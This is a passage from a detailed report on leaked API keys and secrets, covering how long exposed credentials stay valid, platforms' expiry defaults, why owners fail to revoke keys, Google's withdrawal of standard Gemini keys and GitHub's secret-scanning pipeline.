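When more keys leak each year, the median age falls because more of the keys are recent. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The table shows what happens if leaks in the example grow by 34% every year, and then if the scan also misses the most recent 354 days, as the GitHub scan did. In every row, keys remain valid for as long as they did before.

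| Example | Median age of the live keys |
|---|---|
| 100 leaks every year | 5 years |
| Leaks grow by 34% a year | 2.2 years |
| Same growth, and no keys from the last 354 days | 3.1 years |

The last result matches the 3.1 years in the real GitHub scan, but the match is not evidence that neglected keys last ten years. If the 10 long-lived keys in the example never stopped working, the median age would rise only to 3.3 years. When the rate of leaks grows this fast, the median age mostly reflects that growth and gives very little information about how long keys last.

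The live credentials on GitHub do show growth of about this size. Those dating from the year before 29 February 2024 average roughly 8,100 a month, and those from the following 17 months average 11,600. Much of this growth comes from the increase in new code. The copy contains 451 million files last changed in 2014 and 10.4 billion last changed in 2024.

Truffle Security corrects for this by dividing the live credentials from each year by the files from the same year. The rate still rose, from 3.72 per million files for 2014 to 11.62 for 2025. But the keys from 2014 had eleven more years in which to stop working, and the count includes only those that didn't. If they had failed at 8.6% a year, the rate estimated above for GitGuardian's older keys, only about 37% would have been left, and the original figure for 2014 would have been around 10 per million files. The 8.6% comes from a different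 set of keys, so this correction is rough, but it is large enough to remove most of the apparent rise.

The scans are good evidence that at least 543,699 credentials still worked after being public for almost a year or longer, including about 54,000 that had been public for more than seven years. Anyone who finds one of these keys can use it, whatever happened to the millions of others.

### How 88%, 64% and 8% can all be right

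Truffle Security found that 88% of the AWS keys it retested still worked, compared with 64% of the keys GitGuardian had found in 2022. Both companies started with keys they knew had worked, so the gap can't come from one of them counting keys that were already invalid.

The time between the tests differed, though. GitGuardian retested its keys after three to four years. Truffle Security had found its keys at various times over the previous four years, and it doesn't give the average wait before the retest. Its largest single source was Hugging Face, with 8,482 of the 64,024 keys. If many of those were among the 10,616 it retested, and came from the big scan it published in 2026, they may have had only weeks or months to stop working. If 8.6% of working keys failed each year, 88% would still work after about 17 months.

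GitGuardian's results also include the burst of revocations soon after a leak, which Truffle Security's results largely miss, as they did for the GitLab and Bitbucket keys. Many of the AWS keys Truffle Security found were in old commits, container images and datasets, where they may have been for years.

AWS keys are not unusually long-lived, at least on GitHub. In GitGuardian's 2023 data, about a third of them stopped working within five days, compared with 8.4% of all keys. Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket. The 88% therefore reflects which AWS keys the company retested more than how long AWS keys generally last.

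The GitHub scan produced a much lower figure for AWS keys. OpenNET's *В GitHub выявлено 543 тысячи оставленных в репозиториях действующих токенов* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the scan, reports that only 8% of those in the copy worked. The 8% is a share of all the AWS keys that the scanner recognised, including keys revoked long before and perhaps some that had never worked, while the 88% is a share of keys that worked when Truffle Security first found them. An AWS key found in old public code probably doesn't work, but one that does will probably still work months later.

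Whether a leaked key still works also depends on where it leaked. The next table compares the share of keys that worked in the GitHub copy with the share that worked in the web scan by Demir and colleagues.

| Service | In GitHub code | On web pages |
|---|---|---|
| SendGrid (email delivery) | 40% | 40% |
| AWS | 8% | 19% |
| Stripe | 4% | 42% |
| Slack | 2% | 51% |

One likely cause is that GitHub reports many of the keys it finds to their issuers, and nobody does the same for the web as a whole. A key on a working website is also more likely to be in use, which gives its owner a reason to keep it active. The GitHub keys also had to last at least 354 days to count as live, while keys on web pages could be new. None of this explains why the SendGrid percentages are the same.

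The differences between types are even larger. Only one of 101,886 tokens for npm, a site that distributes JavaScript software, still worked, compared with 11,465 of 12,985 logins (88%) for PostgreSQL databases.

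## Which keys expire by default

Expiry rules probably explain part of the gap between npm tokens and PostgreSQL logins. npm tokens that can publish software now expire within 90 days, while a database password normally works until somebody changes it.

Most issuers' rules fall between requiring keys to expire and offering no expiry at all. OpenAI lets the creator of a key add an end date but doesn't require one. Anthropic makes the creator choose when the key expires, although "Never" is an option. If a user enters no date for one of GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens, it expires after 30 days. Some issuers also cancel keys that nobody has used for a long time.

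The default expiration setting matters most for keys that end up forgotten. A developer who needs a key for a quick experiment will probably accept the default, and nobody is likely to add an expiration date later.

### An audit of 20 credentials

*Keys That Never Die*, Vashisht's July 2026 audit for the security company Identra, compares the expiry rules for 20 types of credential from 19 platforms (GitHub counts twice because its two kinds of token follow different rules). For each type, Vashisht read the platform's official documentation and recorded whether the credential expires by default and whether an administrator can impose a maximum lifetime.

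Seven of the 20 expire by default: GitHub's fine-grained tokens and credentials from GitLab, npm, Atlassian, Microsoft Azure, Databricks and Snowflake. The default lifetimes range from 7 days for npm tokens with write access to a typical 730 days at Databricks.

Five other types of credential never expire unless somebody acts, according to the platforms that issue them: AWS access keys, Google Cloud service account keys, Slack tokens, HubSpot private app tokens and the tokens that keep other companies' apps connected to Salesforce. HubSpot emails administrators a reminder after 180 days, but the token keeps working if they ignore it.

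The remaining eight have no stated default, and Vashisht did not assume that they never expire. Notion's documentation doesn't mention expiry. DigitalOcean's describes a field for the expiry date but doesn't give its default value. Zoom's access tokens last an hour, but Zoom gives no lifetime for the secret that a program uses to obtain them. Some of the eight presumably last indefinitely, so five is probably too low a count of credentials that never expire.

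The audit covers companies' documentation about their credentials, not what customers do with them. A team can replace its AWS key every month or choose "Never" as the expiration for every Anthropic key. Documentation can also be out of date, or a company can change its rules, as OpenAI did two months later.

OpenAI added expiry dates for API keys on 10 September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI API Key Expiration* (2026), a guide for web agencies. OpenAI's *Changelog* doesn't list this feature between January and early August, so the audit was probably right when it found no expiry feature in July. OpenAI's *Production best practices* now strongly recommends setting an expiry date but doesn't require one. Administrators can enforce a maximum key lifetime for a project or the whole organisation.

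A program can also create OpenAI keys for service accounts through an administration interface. Digital Matters reports that such a key can be set to last from one second to 365 days, and that a key without an expiry date doesn't expire unless a policy requires one.

By Vashisht's criteria, OpenAI now belongs with the platforms that say their keys don't expire by default. That changes the totals to seven key types that expire by default, six that don't and seven with no stated default. The number of key types for which administrators can set a maximum lifetime rises from nine to ten.

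The next table compares ten widely used credentials. The row for the French AI company Mistral, which the audit left out, follows Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows also follow the companies' own documentation, and the rest follow the audit.

| Credential | If the creator sets no date | Upper limit | Can an administrator impose a maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | never expires | none | no setting documented |
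| Google Cloud service account key | never expires | none | yes, for new keys |
| GitHub fine-grained token | 30 days | depends on the organisation's policy | yes |
| GitHub classic token | no default stated | none | no, but an organisation can block the type |
| GitLab personal token | 365 days | an end date is compulsory | yes, in the most expensive edition |
| npm granular token | 7 days with write access | 90 days | no setting documented; npm sets the limit |
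| Atlassian API token | 1 year | 1 year, unless a policy allows "Never" | yes |
| OpenAI project key | no end date | none | yes, since September 2026 |
| Anthropic API key | the creator has to choose | none; "Never" is an option | yes, which removes "Never" |
| Mistral API key | no end date | none | yes |

An administrator's limit on key lifetime has no effect until someone turns it on. Vashisht describes the controls in the audit as off by default, and Mistral's is also off by default. If nobody in an organisation changes the settings, its keys therefore get the default lifetime.

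Mistral administrators can set a maximum lifetime for API keys. Under a 90-day maximum, a developer who leaves the expiration date blank or requests a year gets a key that lasts 90 days. Mistral enforces the maximum on its own servers, so creating a key from a program doesn't get around it.

Leaked keys often stop working even if they have no expiry date. AWS and Slack credentials never expire by default, but only 8% of the AWS keys and 2% of the Slack tokens in Truffle Security's GitHub scan still worked. Owners or issuers had presumably revoked most of the others.

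### Why newer key types expire more often

Vashisht found that credentials designed recently or revised after an incident usually expire by default, while most that never expire are old designs. For example, when the payments company Paddle introduced a new format for its keys, it gave them a default lifetime of 90 days (*API key improvements*).

The likely reason is that a company can't easily add an end date to a key type that customers already use. Customers have written programs that depend on the key continuing to work, and many have no procedure for replacing it. A new type has no such programs yet, and everyone who adopts it can see the end date from the start. Atlassian changed an existing type in stages. It gave tokens created after 15 December 2024 a default lifetime of one year and set older ones to expire between March and May 2026.

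GitLab abolished tokens without an expiry date in version 16.0, released in May 2023. According to GitLab's documentation, it set existing tokens without an expiry date to expire one year after the upgrade, so customers had a year to find every program that used one.

npm tightened its rules after attacks in 2025 in which criminals took over developers' accounts and published malicious versions of their software packages. npm's limits are strict probably because the damage from such a leak reaches far beyond the owner of the token. One stolen token can let an attacker infect everyone who installs the package, and those people have no say in how carefully its developer looks after the token.

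GitHub, which owns npm, also announced in December 2025 that it had revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens. This is probably the main reason only one of the 101,886 npm tokens in the GitHub scan still worked. The 90-day limit for new tokens cannot be the only reason, because the tokens in the scan had leaked by August 2025.

The age of the design only partly explains why some keys don't expire by default. OpenAI revised its rules in 2026 and still lets keys last indefinitely. Mistral is a young company and has the same default. Google introduced a new type of key for its Gemini models in 2026, and its guide to those keys mentions no expiry date.

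Another explanation is that companies treat credentials for people differently from credentials for programs. Of the seven types that expire by default, all but Azure's client secrets are mainly tokens that belong to a user's account. Slack's bot tokens, HubSpot's private app tokens and Google Cloud's service account keys, which do not expire by default, belong to programs meant to run unattended. A developer whose personal token expires can create another, but when a program's key expires, the program stops, possibly along with everything that depends on it. Both explanations fit the audit, and 20 cases are too few to distinguish between them.

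### Why a new policy often doesn't apply to old keys

When an administrator sets a 90-day maximum lifetime for Mistral API keys, existing keys keep their original expiration dates, and those without one still never expire. Mistral doesn't revoke existing keys or set a deadline for replacing them. Someone has to rotate an old key to bring it under the limit.

Mistral exempts existing keys from its maximum lifetime so that existing programs keep working. OpenAI's and Google Cloud's maximums also apply only to new keys. OpenAI also lets administrators forbid particular types of key or block the creation of new keys altogether, but neither setting affects existing keys. At Anthropic, nobody can change a key's expiry date after the key is created, so a maximum set later presumably can't shorten an older key's life.

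Suppose a company has 100 keys without an end date and adopts a 90-day maximum for new keys. The first new keys expire three months later, but the policy doesn't end any of the 100 old ones. If those stopped working at 8.6% a year, the rate estimated earlier for GitGuardian's 2022 keys, about 64 would still work after five years. That rate comes from leaked keys at other organisations, and a company that has just adopted a policy may be more careful.

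The old keys are also the most likely to be forgotten, because their creators have had more time to change jobs and the projects more time to close. A policy for new keys prevents the number of permanent keys from growing, but someone still has to review the existing ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give administrators a list of keys with their end dates, which are blank for permanent keys. OpenAI's list also shows when each key was last used, according to Digital Matters.

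### Cancelling keys that nobody uses

An issuer can see when a key last made a request, so it can cancel keys that have been idle for a long time. GitHub automatically removes personal access tokens that have not been used for a year, according to its documentation as of 2025. This includes classic tokens, so a classic token with no expiration date can still stop working without anyone revoking it.

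Google introduced a narrower rule for Gemini. Since 7 May 2026, it has blocked keys that have been dormant for "an extended period" and are *unrestricted*, meaning that the customer has not limited them to particular services. Google's guide doesn't specify the number of days. The owner of a blocked key has to create a new one or use another key that has restrictions. Google didn't apply the rule to dormant keys that already had restrictions.

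Cancelling idle keys causes little disruption, because few programs depend on a key that hasn't been used for a year. It also requires no action from the owner, so it works on keys that everyone has forgotten.

A forgotten key can still be in use. Suppose a developer writes a program that copies exchange rates into a spreadsheet every night, then leaves the company. Nobody opens the spreadsheet any more, but the program still runs. It uses its key every night, so the key would not expire for inactivity, but it would expire if it had a maximum lifetime.

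| Situation | Cancelled after a year without use | 90-day maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No program uses the key | stops working after a year | stops within 90 days |
| A forgotten program uses it every night | keeps working | stops within 90 days, and the program fails |
| A thief starts using an idle key after 11 months | keeps working | had already stopped |
| A program uses it once every 13 months | stops before the second use | stops before the second use |

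The more serious weakness is that the issuer counts a thief's requests as ordinary use, so it won't cancel a leaked key for inactivity while the thief keeps using it.

### How Google withdrew standard keys from Gemini

Google is replacing *standard keys* for Gemini with *authorization keys*. A standard key identifies which customer's project to bill, but not who is calling. An authorization key authenticates requests as a particular service account and, by default, works only with Gemini.

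The old type had become dangerous because customers had published keys for harmless purposes, such as displaying maps, and those keys could gain access to Gemini without their owners noticing. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) links the change to a warning Truffle issued in February and cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft.

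Google withdrew the old keys in steps. It blocked dormant unrestricted keys on 7 May and switched new keys created in AI Studio, its website for developers using Gemini, to the new type on 28 May, according to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026). On 19 June, Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted key. Google planned to refuse all remaining standard keys in September.

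The June step blocked the keys but did not revoke them. Google told developers that owners could either restrict an existing key to Gemini or create a new one. An owner could therefore get an old key working again with a few clicks, but a forgotten key would stay blocked because nobody would restrict it. A blocked key could presumably still call other Google services, such as maps.

Many leaked keys kept working after the June step. Google already restricted keys created in AI Studio to Gemini, so forgotten keys of that kind stayed valid without any action from their owners. In late July, more than five weeks after the change, Truffle Security tested the keys from its GitHub scan and found that 31,374 Gemini keys still worked. They had all leaked by August 2025, long before AI Studio switched to the new type, so almost all were probably standard keys. The September step would have disabled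 them together, without anyone having to find their owners.

It is unclear whether Google began refusing all standard keys. On 7 September 2026, its guide still described this as a future change and gave only the month. Abbi Labs, which sells a scanner for exposed keys, updated its own guide on 29 November, citing Google's. The Abbi Labs guide says that Gemini rejects unrestricted standard keys and recommends restricting a key as one way to fix failed requests. That fix would not work if Gemini refused every standard key, which suggests that Google had postponed the change, but Abbi Labs may not have noticed that it took effect. Without confirmation from Google, it is not safe to assume that an old restricted key has stopped working.

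Withdrawing a key type also causes trouble for people who replace their old keys. In *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user suspects that older versions of the AI agent programs OpenClaw and OpenCode reject valid new keys. These versions apparently check for the old key format, so a new key produces an error before the program contacts Google.

### The case against forced expiry

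The main argument against forced expiry is that it breaks working programs. According to Digital Matters, a forgotten key then causes an outage instead of remaining a permanent risk. The outage is likely to be hard to fix, because nobody remembers which program used the key or where it is stored. Some outages also go unnoticed at first. If the key for a nightly backup expires, the company may not find out until it needs the backup.

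Anthropic emails a key's creator seven days before the key expires if its lifetime was at least 14 days, and one day before if it was at least seven. Keys with lifetimes under seven days expire without warning. Anthropic's old workspace keys can remain valid after their creator leaves the company that uses them, so some of these emails may go to people who can no longer act on them. Paddle can also notify a customer's software, which can then alert whoever is now responsible for the key or start replacing it.

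Frequent replacement also takes work. An agency with one key for each of 12 clients would replace about 49 keys a year under a 90-day maximum, compared with 12 under a one-year maximum. Each replacement is a chance to make a mistake, such as pasting the new key into the same public file as the old one. People who tire of replacing keys may choose "Never" wherever they can.

Expiry does little to stop a thief who uses a key quickly. The developer with the $82,000 bill lost the money in two days, and even npm's 7-day default could leave a stolen key working for longer than that. A key that leaks at a random point in its life has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 45 days for a key set to a 90-day maximum.

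Expiry has a much clearer benefit for old leaks. Every one of the 543,699 live credentials in the GitHub scan had been public for at least 354 days when Truffle Security tested it. A one-year maximum lifetime would have disabled nearly all of them by then, even if no owner had learned of the leak, because only credentials created in the last 11 days before the copying ended could still have worked. A 90-day limit would have disabled them sooner but required four times as many replacements.

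Another argument for expiry, from Vashisht, is that it forces a person to confirm from time to time that access is still necessary. Identra sells products for managing such access, so it has an interest in this view, but the argument is reasonable where people replace keys by hand. It is weaker where a program replaces them. If the exchange-rate program could renew its own key, it would keep its access indefinitely without anyone having to confirm that it was still necessary.

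For most keys, mandatory expiry after about a year seems worth the occasional outage, provided the owner gets a warning and can replace the key quickly. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends rotating each key before it expires. Owners who have forgotten a key won't do this, so they will have the outages. An issuer could make these less disruptive by letting owners reactivate an expired key for a few days. Anthropic already lets owners re-enable keys they have disabled.

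## Why owners leave leaked and forgotten keys in place

Some owners never revoke a leaked or forgotten key because they don't know it has leaked or still exists. Some hide the key and think this cancels it. Others know it still works but leave it alone, often because revoking it could break their own programs. A warning can help an owner who hasn't noticed a leak, but it does little for one who fears causing an outage.

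### Owners who don't know about the leak

Truffle Security says most developers whose keys leak don't know about it. In its study of GitLab and Bitbucket, 63.7% of the developers had not tried to fix the leak. That fits the claim, but it would also fit if owners knew about the leak and were unwilling to act. A better test is to tell owners about the leak and see what they do.

Demir and colleagues reported the live keys from their web scan to the websites that had exposed them. They sent 9,746 emails to any security contacts the websites had published and to standard addresses such as security@ and webmaster@. More than half bounced, but about 1,700 of the 2,435 intended recipients received at least one. In each email, the researchers gave the service, the first part of the key and the page where it appeared, and suggested removing and revoking the key.

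Only 70 people replied. Of the 53 who acknowledged the problem, 39 (roughly three quarters) had not known about it and about 14 had. But these respondents represent only 3% of the websites reached, and someone who had knowingly left a key in public may be less willing to reply and admit it.

The owners' actions are better evidence. Over the next two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites halved, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked, so 44% had stopped. By then, the number of visible keys had risen again to 1,019. The researchers think developers put keys back by accident.

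The emails probably caused most of the early revocations, because 26% of the keys whose owners were emailed stopped working within two weeks, while the old keys in GitGuardian's retests stopped working at a rate of less than 9% a year. The study had no comparison group of owners who received no warning.

El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, report a similar result from cloud storage. They searched *buckets* (online storage folders) left open to the public and found 215 working credentials. Working with CSIRT.global, an organisation that reports security problems to those affected, they identified the owners of 160 and looked for the right contact at each, sometimes through LinkedIn. Five months later, owners had revoked 70 of the 160, hidden another 25 without revoking them, and done nothing about the other 65.

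| Study | Where the credentials were | Time after the warnings | Stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | websites | 172 days | 44% |
| El Yadmani and colleagues | open cloud storage | 5 months | 44% |
| Truffle Security | GitLab and Bitbucket | 6 months | 19% |

The two 44% results cover only owners the researchers managed to contact. Truffle Security doesn't report how many of its warnings arrived, so undelivered warnings may explain part of the gap.

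A warning seems to have been enough to get owners to act on roughly four in ten of the keys in the first two studies. The true share of unaware owners could be higher, because some emails presumably went unread, or lower, because a stranger's warning can also prompt owners who already knew.

### Warnings that nobody answers

Most owners don't reply to a warning. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) describes GitGuardian and Google's attempt to warn the owners of the 2,622 leaked private keys whose website certificates were still valid in September 2025. These are not API keys, but a thief with one may be able to impersonate the website.

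The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 recipients, including 600 organisations they had identified by name, and received 54 answers. GitGuardian (2026) reports a 9% response rate, which is 54 out of 600, but the rate is about 3% if all 1,706 recipients are counted. Wrong addresses can't fully explain the low response, because only 36% of the companies the researchers had identified with near certainty replied.

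Some recipients didn't see why the leak mattered. The researchers submitted nine reports through companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Three companies asked for proof that the leak could do harm, three closed the report without acting, and three dealt with it properly.

Some owners act on a report without replying, so a low response rate can understate how many acted. In the cloud storage study, owners took some action on 95 credentials, but only 20 organisations wrote back. Demir and colleagues never heard from a national energy company or a supplier of software to a country's major banks, but both revoked their keys.

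After three weeks, the GitGuardian and Google team contacted the companies that had issued the certificates, and those companies revoked most of them within 48 hours. By January 2026, the campaign had achieved about 94% remediation. GitGuardian reports 97%, with 84 certificates still valid, but this leaves out another 78 that Ferry and colleagues found still valid among those missing from the database they had used for the count. By then 58% of the certificates had passed their end dates, and some of those would have stopped working without the campaign.

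### Fixes that leave the key working

In his 2023 tracking of GitHub leaks, Leon found that more than half of the keys developers removed still worked. He calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of how to deal with a leak. But his data can't show what the developers believed, and some may have removed the key first and meant to revoke it later.

*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) reports a late-2021 survey of 109 developers, a third of whom had experienced a leak. The developers described in their own words how they had dealt with a leak or how they would. Only 59 (54%) mentioned renewing or revoking the secret, while 19 mentioned cleaning the project's history and 12 mentioned deleting the secret from the current code. Some of the 50 who didn't mention renewal or revocation may have known it was necessary and not thought to write it down, so the survey probably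 overstates how many developers don't know this.

In 2022 the researchers interviewed 14 developers who had been through a leak. Ten had revoked or replaced the secret, but three had done neither. Misconceptions about how Git works came up repeatedly. One developer, who said leaks happened four or five times a year, had asked nobody for help because they "knew what to do", but their fix left the secrets usable.

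Five of the 14 called the process cumbersome, and four complained that the procedure was complicated and new to them. Three discovered their leak only weeks after GitHub notified them. One survey respondent described a project leader who dismissed the entire team over a leak. The researchers point out that such punishments may discourage people from reporting leaks, and that developers who don't report them get no advice on the right fix.

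Truffle Security lists other fixes that don't work. In 2.3% of cases on GitLab and Bitbucket, the developer had deleted the repository or made it private, which can make things worse because the owner may no longer be able to look up which key to revoke. In 5.9% of the repositories, developers removed a secret and later put it or another one back in the code. These percentages don't show how often developers choose the wrong fix, because the study looked at keys that still worked and so left out most of the developers who had revoked theirs.

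### Why replacing a shared key is hard

If only one program uses a key, replacing it may take a few minutes. Suppose instead that a company uses one key for its email service in its online shop, its invoicing system, its password-reset page and a report that runs once a quarter. To replace the key without an outage, somebody has to:

1. find every program that uses the old key;
2. create a new key with the same permissions;
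3. put the new key into each program, which may mean rebuilding the program or asking another team or an outside supplier to do it;
4. check that each program works with the new key;
5. revoke the old key.

The first step, finding every program that uses the key, is the hardest because the issuer's records may show that the key is in use but not which program is using it. GitGuardian notes that teams copy keys into several repositories, build systems and container images, and share them with suppliers. It also examined data that malware had stolen from 6,943 computers, including at least 3,760 secrets that still worked. Each of these secrets appeared in an average of about eight places on the same machine. Many of those copies were probably unused, but the owner would have to check them.

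Even a careful search can easily miss a program that uses the key. If 20 programs use a key and the owner has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This assumes the chances are independent. In practice, when one person has forgotten a program, often nobody else remembers it either.

Written instructions may be out of date too. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent has to replace a leaked billing key. The instructions in the repository were written when only one service used the key, but several now do. The agent has to move each service to the new key, and it fails a check if it revokes the old key while a running program still depends on it.

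An owner can disable the old key temporarily to find out which programs still use it. A program that runs every minute will fail quickly, but one that produces a quarterly report might not fail for up to three months. The person who leaked the key may not be able to disable it. Truffle Security points out that in many organisations, developers don't have permission to revoke the keys they use.

Revoking a key can also seem riskier than leaving it in place. If the shop stops working, everyone will notice within minutes and know who revoked the key. A thief may never use a key that is left alone, or may use it without anyone noticing. GitGuardian says that many teams therefore "do nothing". The company itself tried to contact certificate owners before asking anyone to revoke their certificates, partly because "revoking breaks production", according to its conference slides.

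El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that the same fear leads owners to hide a file rather than revoke the key in it. In one of their cases, AWS credentials from a government body gave access to 230 storage buckets. The owner admitted the problem a day after the report and blocked public access to the file. Six days later the file was public again, perhaps because an automated system had republished it. The owner blocked access again, but had still not revoked the credentials a month later.

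If shared use makes revocation harder, large organisations should sometimes do worse than medium-sized ones. Among the websites Demir and colleagues had warned, those ranked between 50,000th and 500,000th in popularity revoked keys significantly more often than either the most or the least popular sites. The researchers suggest that the biggest sites use the same key in more places, while the smallest lack the staff or expertise to respond, but they didn't test either explanation.

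### Owners who decide to leave a key public

Some owners know about a leak but don't get round to fixing it. One owner who replied to Demir and colleagues admitted that the issue had "regrettably remained unaddressed". Even a warning from the issuer may not prompt owners to act. Truffle Security found 929 leaked AWS keys that still worked after AWS had flagged them as exposed.

Other owners said their keys were safe to publish. Five described them as public keys and four as read-only. One company explained that its AWS key could only add records to a single stream of data. Hiding the key would have meant running another server, so the company chose to accept and monitor the risk of junk data and higher bills. If the key's permissions were that narrow, this was a reasonable choice.

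Several owners, however, were wrong about what their keys could do. The developer of software for radio transmitters, which manufacturers use in drones and toys, said their GitHub key could only read public repositories. The developer then checked, found it gave full access, and revoked it. Anyone with that key could have tampered with the software before it reached the manufacturers. Another developer had disguised keys in a website's code so that scanners would not flag them.

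Owners also seem more likely to revoke a key when the leak looks dangerous. Within two weeks of the warnings, 55% of the AWS keys had stopped working, compared with one Telegram key and one Bitly key. A stolen cloud key can lead to a large bill or a data breach, whereas a key for a link shortener probably seems harmless.

### Forgotten keys that never leaked

A key that has never leaked can stay forgotten for longer because no outsider will warn the company about it. Surveys of cloud accounts show that old keys are common. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems, reports in the 2026 edition of its *State of Cloud Security* that the share of AWS users with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. A "user" here is an identity within a company's AWS account that can belong to a person or a program.

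Datadog (2025) found that 59% of AWS users, 55% of Google Cloud service accounts and 40% of applications registered with Microsoft's Entra ID had keys more than a year old.

Lack of use is a better sign than age that a key has been forgotten, since a program may use an old key every day under somebody's supervision. Datadog reported in 2024 that 60% of AWS users had an active key more than a year old, and that over half of those users had credentials idle for more than 90 days. So at least 30% of all users had both an old key and an idle credential.

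The rise from 20% to 30% could have happened without companies becoming more careless. If they are creating fewer new AWS users because they are switching to other ways of logging in, the remaining users will be older on average. Each of those old keys still works, whatever the reason for the rise.

GitGuardian's business customers have a similar problem. Of the violations of secret-handling policy that its software flagged, 60.4% involved long-lived secrets that were overdue for replacement. Another 17% involved secrets leaked inside the organisation, 15.6% duplicated secrets and only 5.2% public leaks. GitGuardian says the long-lived secrets had passed their expiration dates, presumably meaning dates set by a policy, because a key that had really expired would no longer work. The 60.4% is a share of the violations found, not of all keys, and it depends on how strict the policies are.

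Developers also seem to take less care with code they expect to stay private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

Keys can stay in code long after the developers who put them there have left. One website owner told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had published credentials with the site, either by accident or for a test. The company later built its current platform from a copy of the same code and carried the mistake over. A new team that inherits such a key may not know what it is for, which makes it easy to overlook and risky to revoke.

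### Bills too small to notice

A forgotten key usually costs nothing by itself because cloud companies charge for usage, so its owner may never see the kind of charge that often reminds people of a forgotten subscription. In its August 2026 study of leaked AWS keys, Truffle Security found that the median spending in the previous month was $0.03 among the 1,059 keys that had permission to view it.

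Fifty accounts had spent far more, over $1,000 each in July, and nine of those had spent over $10,000. Total spending was $420,631, an average of about $397 per key, which is some 13,000 times the median. The typical key in this group therefore gave access to an almost unused account.

Truffle Security concludes that the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment, and that owners don't replace it because it costs them nothing. The spending figures are consistent with the keys belonging to abandoned experiments. The explanation for why owners don't replace them is plausible, but Truffle Security didn't ask any owners. Only about 11% of the keys that still worked could read spending data, and those keys are probably unusual.

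AWS can alert customers when their spending passes a budget they set. Truffle Security could read the budgets of 2,754 accounts, and only 262 (9.5%) had an alert. The median limit was $8, low enough to catch most thieves who use an account to mine cryptocurrency or run expensive AI models.

But a budget alert doesn't detect the leak itself, only misuse that costs money. A thief who copies a small customer database might add only a few cents to the bill. If the owner abandoned the account years ago, the alert may go to an email address that nobody reads. Still, for an account that normally costs three cents a month, an $8 alert is much better than none, because without it the first sign of trouble may be a bill for thousands of dollars.

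### Harmless keys that become valuable

An owner may have good reason to leave a key in public and still end up exposed, because an issuer can change what the key gives access to. Leon describes how this happened to Google's customers in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. For years, Google told developers they could put certain API keys in the public code of a web page, for example to display a map. Google's security checklist for Firebase, its app-building service, said such keys were not secrets.

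The danger came from how Google attached permissions to projects. Suppose a company put a maps key on its website in 2022. Three years later, a developer there switches on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project. Unless someone has restricted the old key to particular services, it now works for Gemini too. Anyone who copies it from the website can run AI models at the company's expense and may be able to read files the company has uploaded to Gemini. Google sent no warning when old keys gained this access.

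Leon's company searched a November 2025 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live Google keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. The total is a minimum, because the archive covers only part of the web.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. It changed its mind on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites, and soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. It has since started withdrawing the whole key type from the service.

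One of Google's own keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The page used it only to identify the project. An engineer who reviewed the key that year would have been right to leave it there, but would have needed to review it again whenever a colleague enabled a new service.

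## What GitHub and the issuers do when a key turns up in public

GitHub searches public code for keys and reports many of them to the companies that issued them. Depending on the issuer, a reported key may stop working within seconds, lose some of its permissions, or keep working with all its permissions while the owner gets an email.

### From the push to the issuer

When developers *push* commits, meaning upload them from their own computer to GitHub, GitHub compares the new text with a list of patterns, one for each type of key it knows. The issuer supplies the pattern. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends giving keys a unique prefix, a highly random string and a 32-bit checksum, which is a few characters calculated from the rest of the key. A scanner can repeat the calculation and discard any string whose checksum doesn't match, so a made-up string of the right shape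 has only about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing.

GitHub's *push protection* can block a push before the key becomes public, if the pattern used to detect the key is reliable enough. The feature started with 69 patterns, because GitHub wanted to block only keys it could detect accurately, without disrupting developers' work. The list now covers more than 200 types of key from over 180 issuers, according to Truffle Security. At the end of February 2024, GitHub began blocking recognised keys by default in all pushes to public repositories. It had detected over a million leaked secrets in those repositories in the first eight weeks of that year, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). Developers can override a block if they think it is a mistake or are in a hurry.

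If the key gets through, GitHub may alert the owner on the repository's security page. In 2024, GitHub announced that these alerts would be on by default for new public repositories belonging to personal accounts (*Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*). The change did not affect existing repositories or new ones belonging to organisations, and an administrator can turn the alerts off. An abandoned project from 2019 may therefore have no alerts, or have alerts that nobody reads. The developer may also hear from GitGuardian, which sent 2.5 million emails about leaks in public commits in 2025, 47% more than the year before.

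When GitHub finds a key in public code, it sends the key, its type and usually the address of the file to a server that the issuer runs. GitHub also checks public npm packages, wikis, and the text of issues, pull requests and discussions. The repository's owner cannot switch off these checks or the reports to the issuer.

GitHub's partner agreement for issuers, which took effect on 17 March (GitHub, 2026), requires the issuer's server to confirm each report within 15 seconds. GitHub may stop sending reports if the server misses that deadline on five or more days in a month and the issuer doesn't fix the problem within 15 days of a warning.

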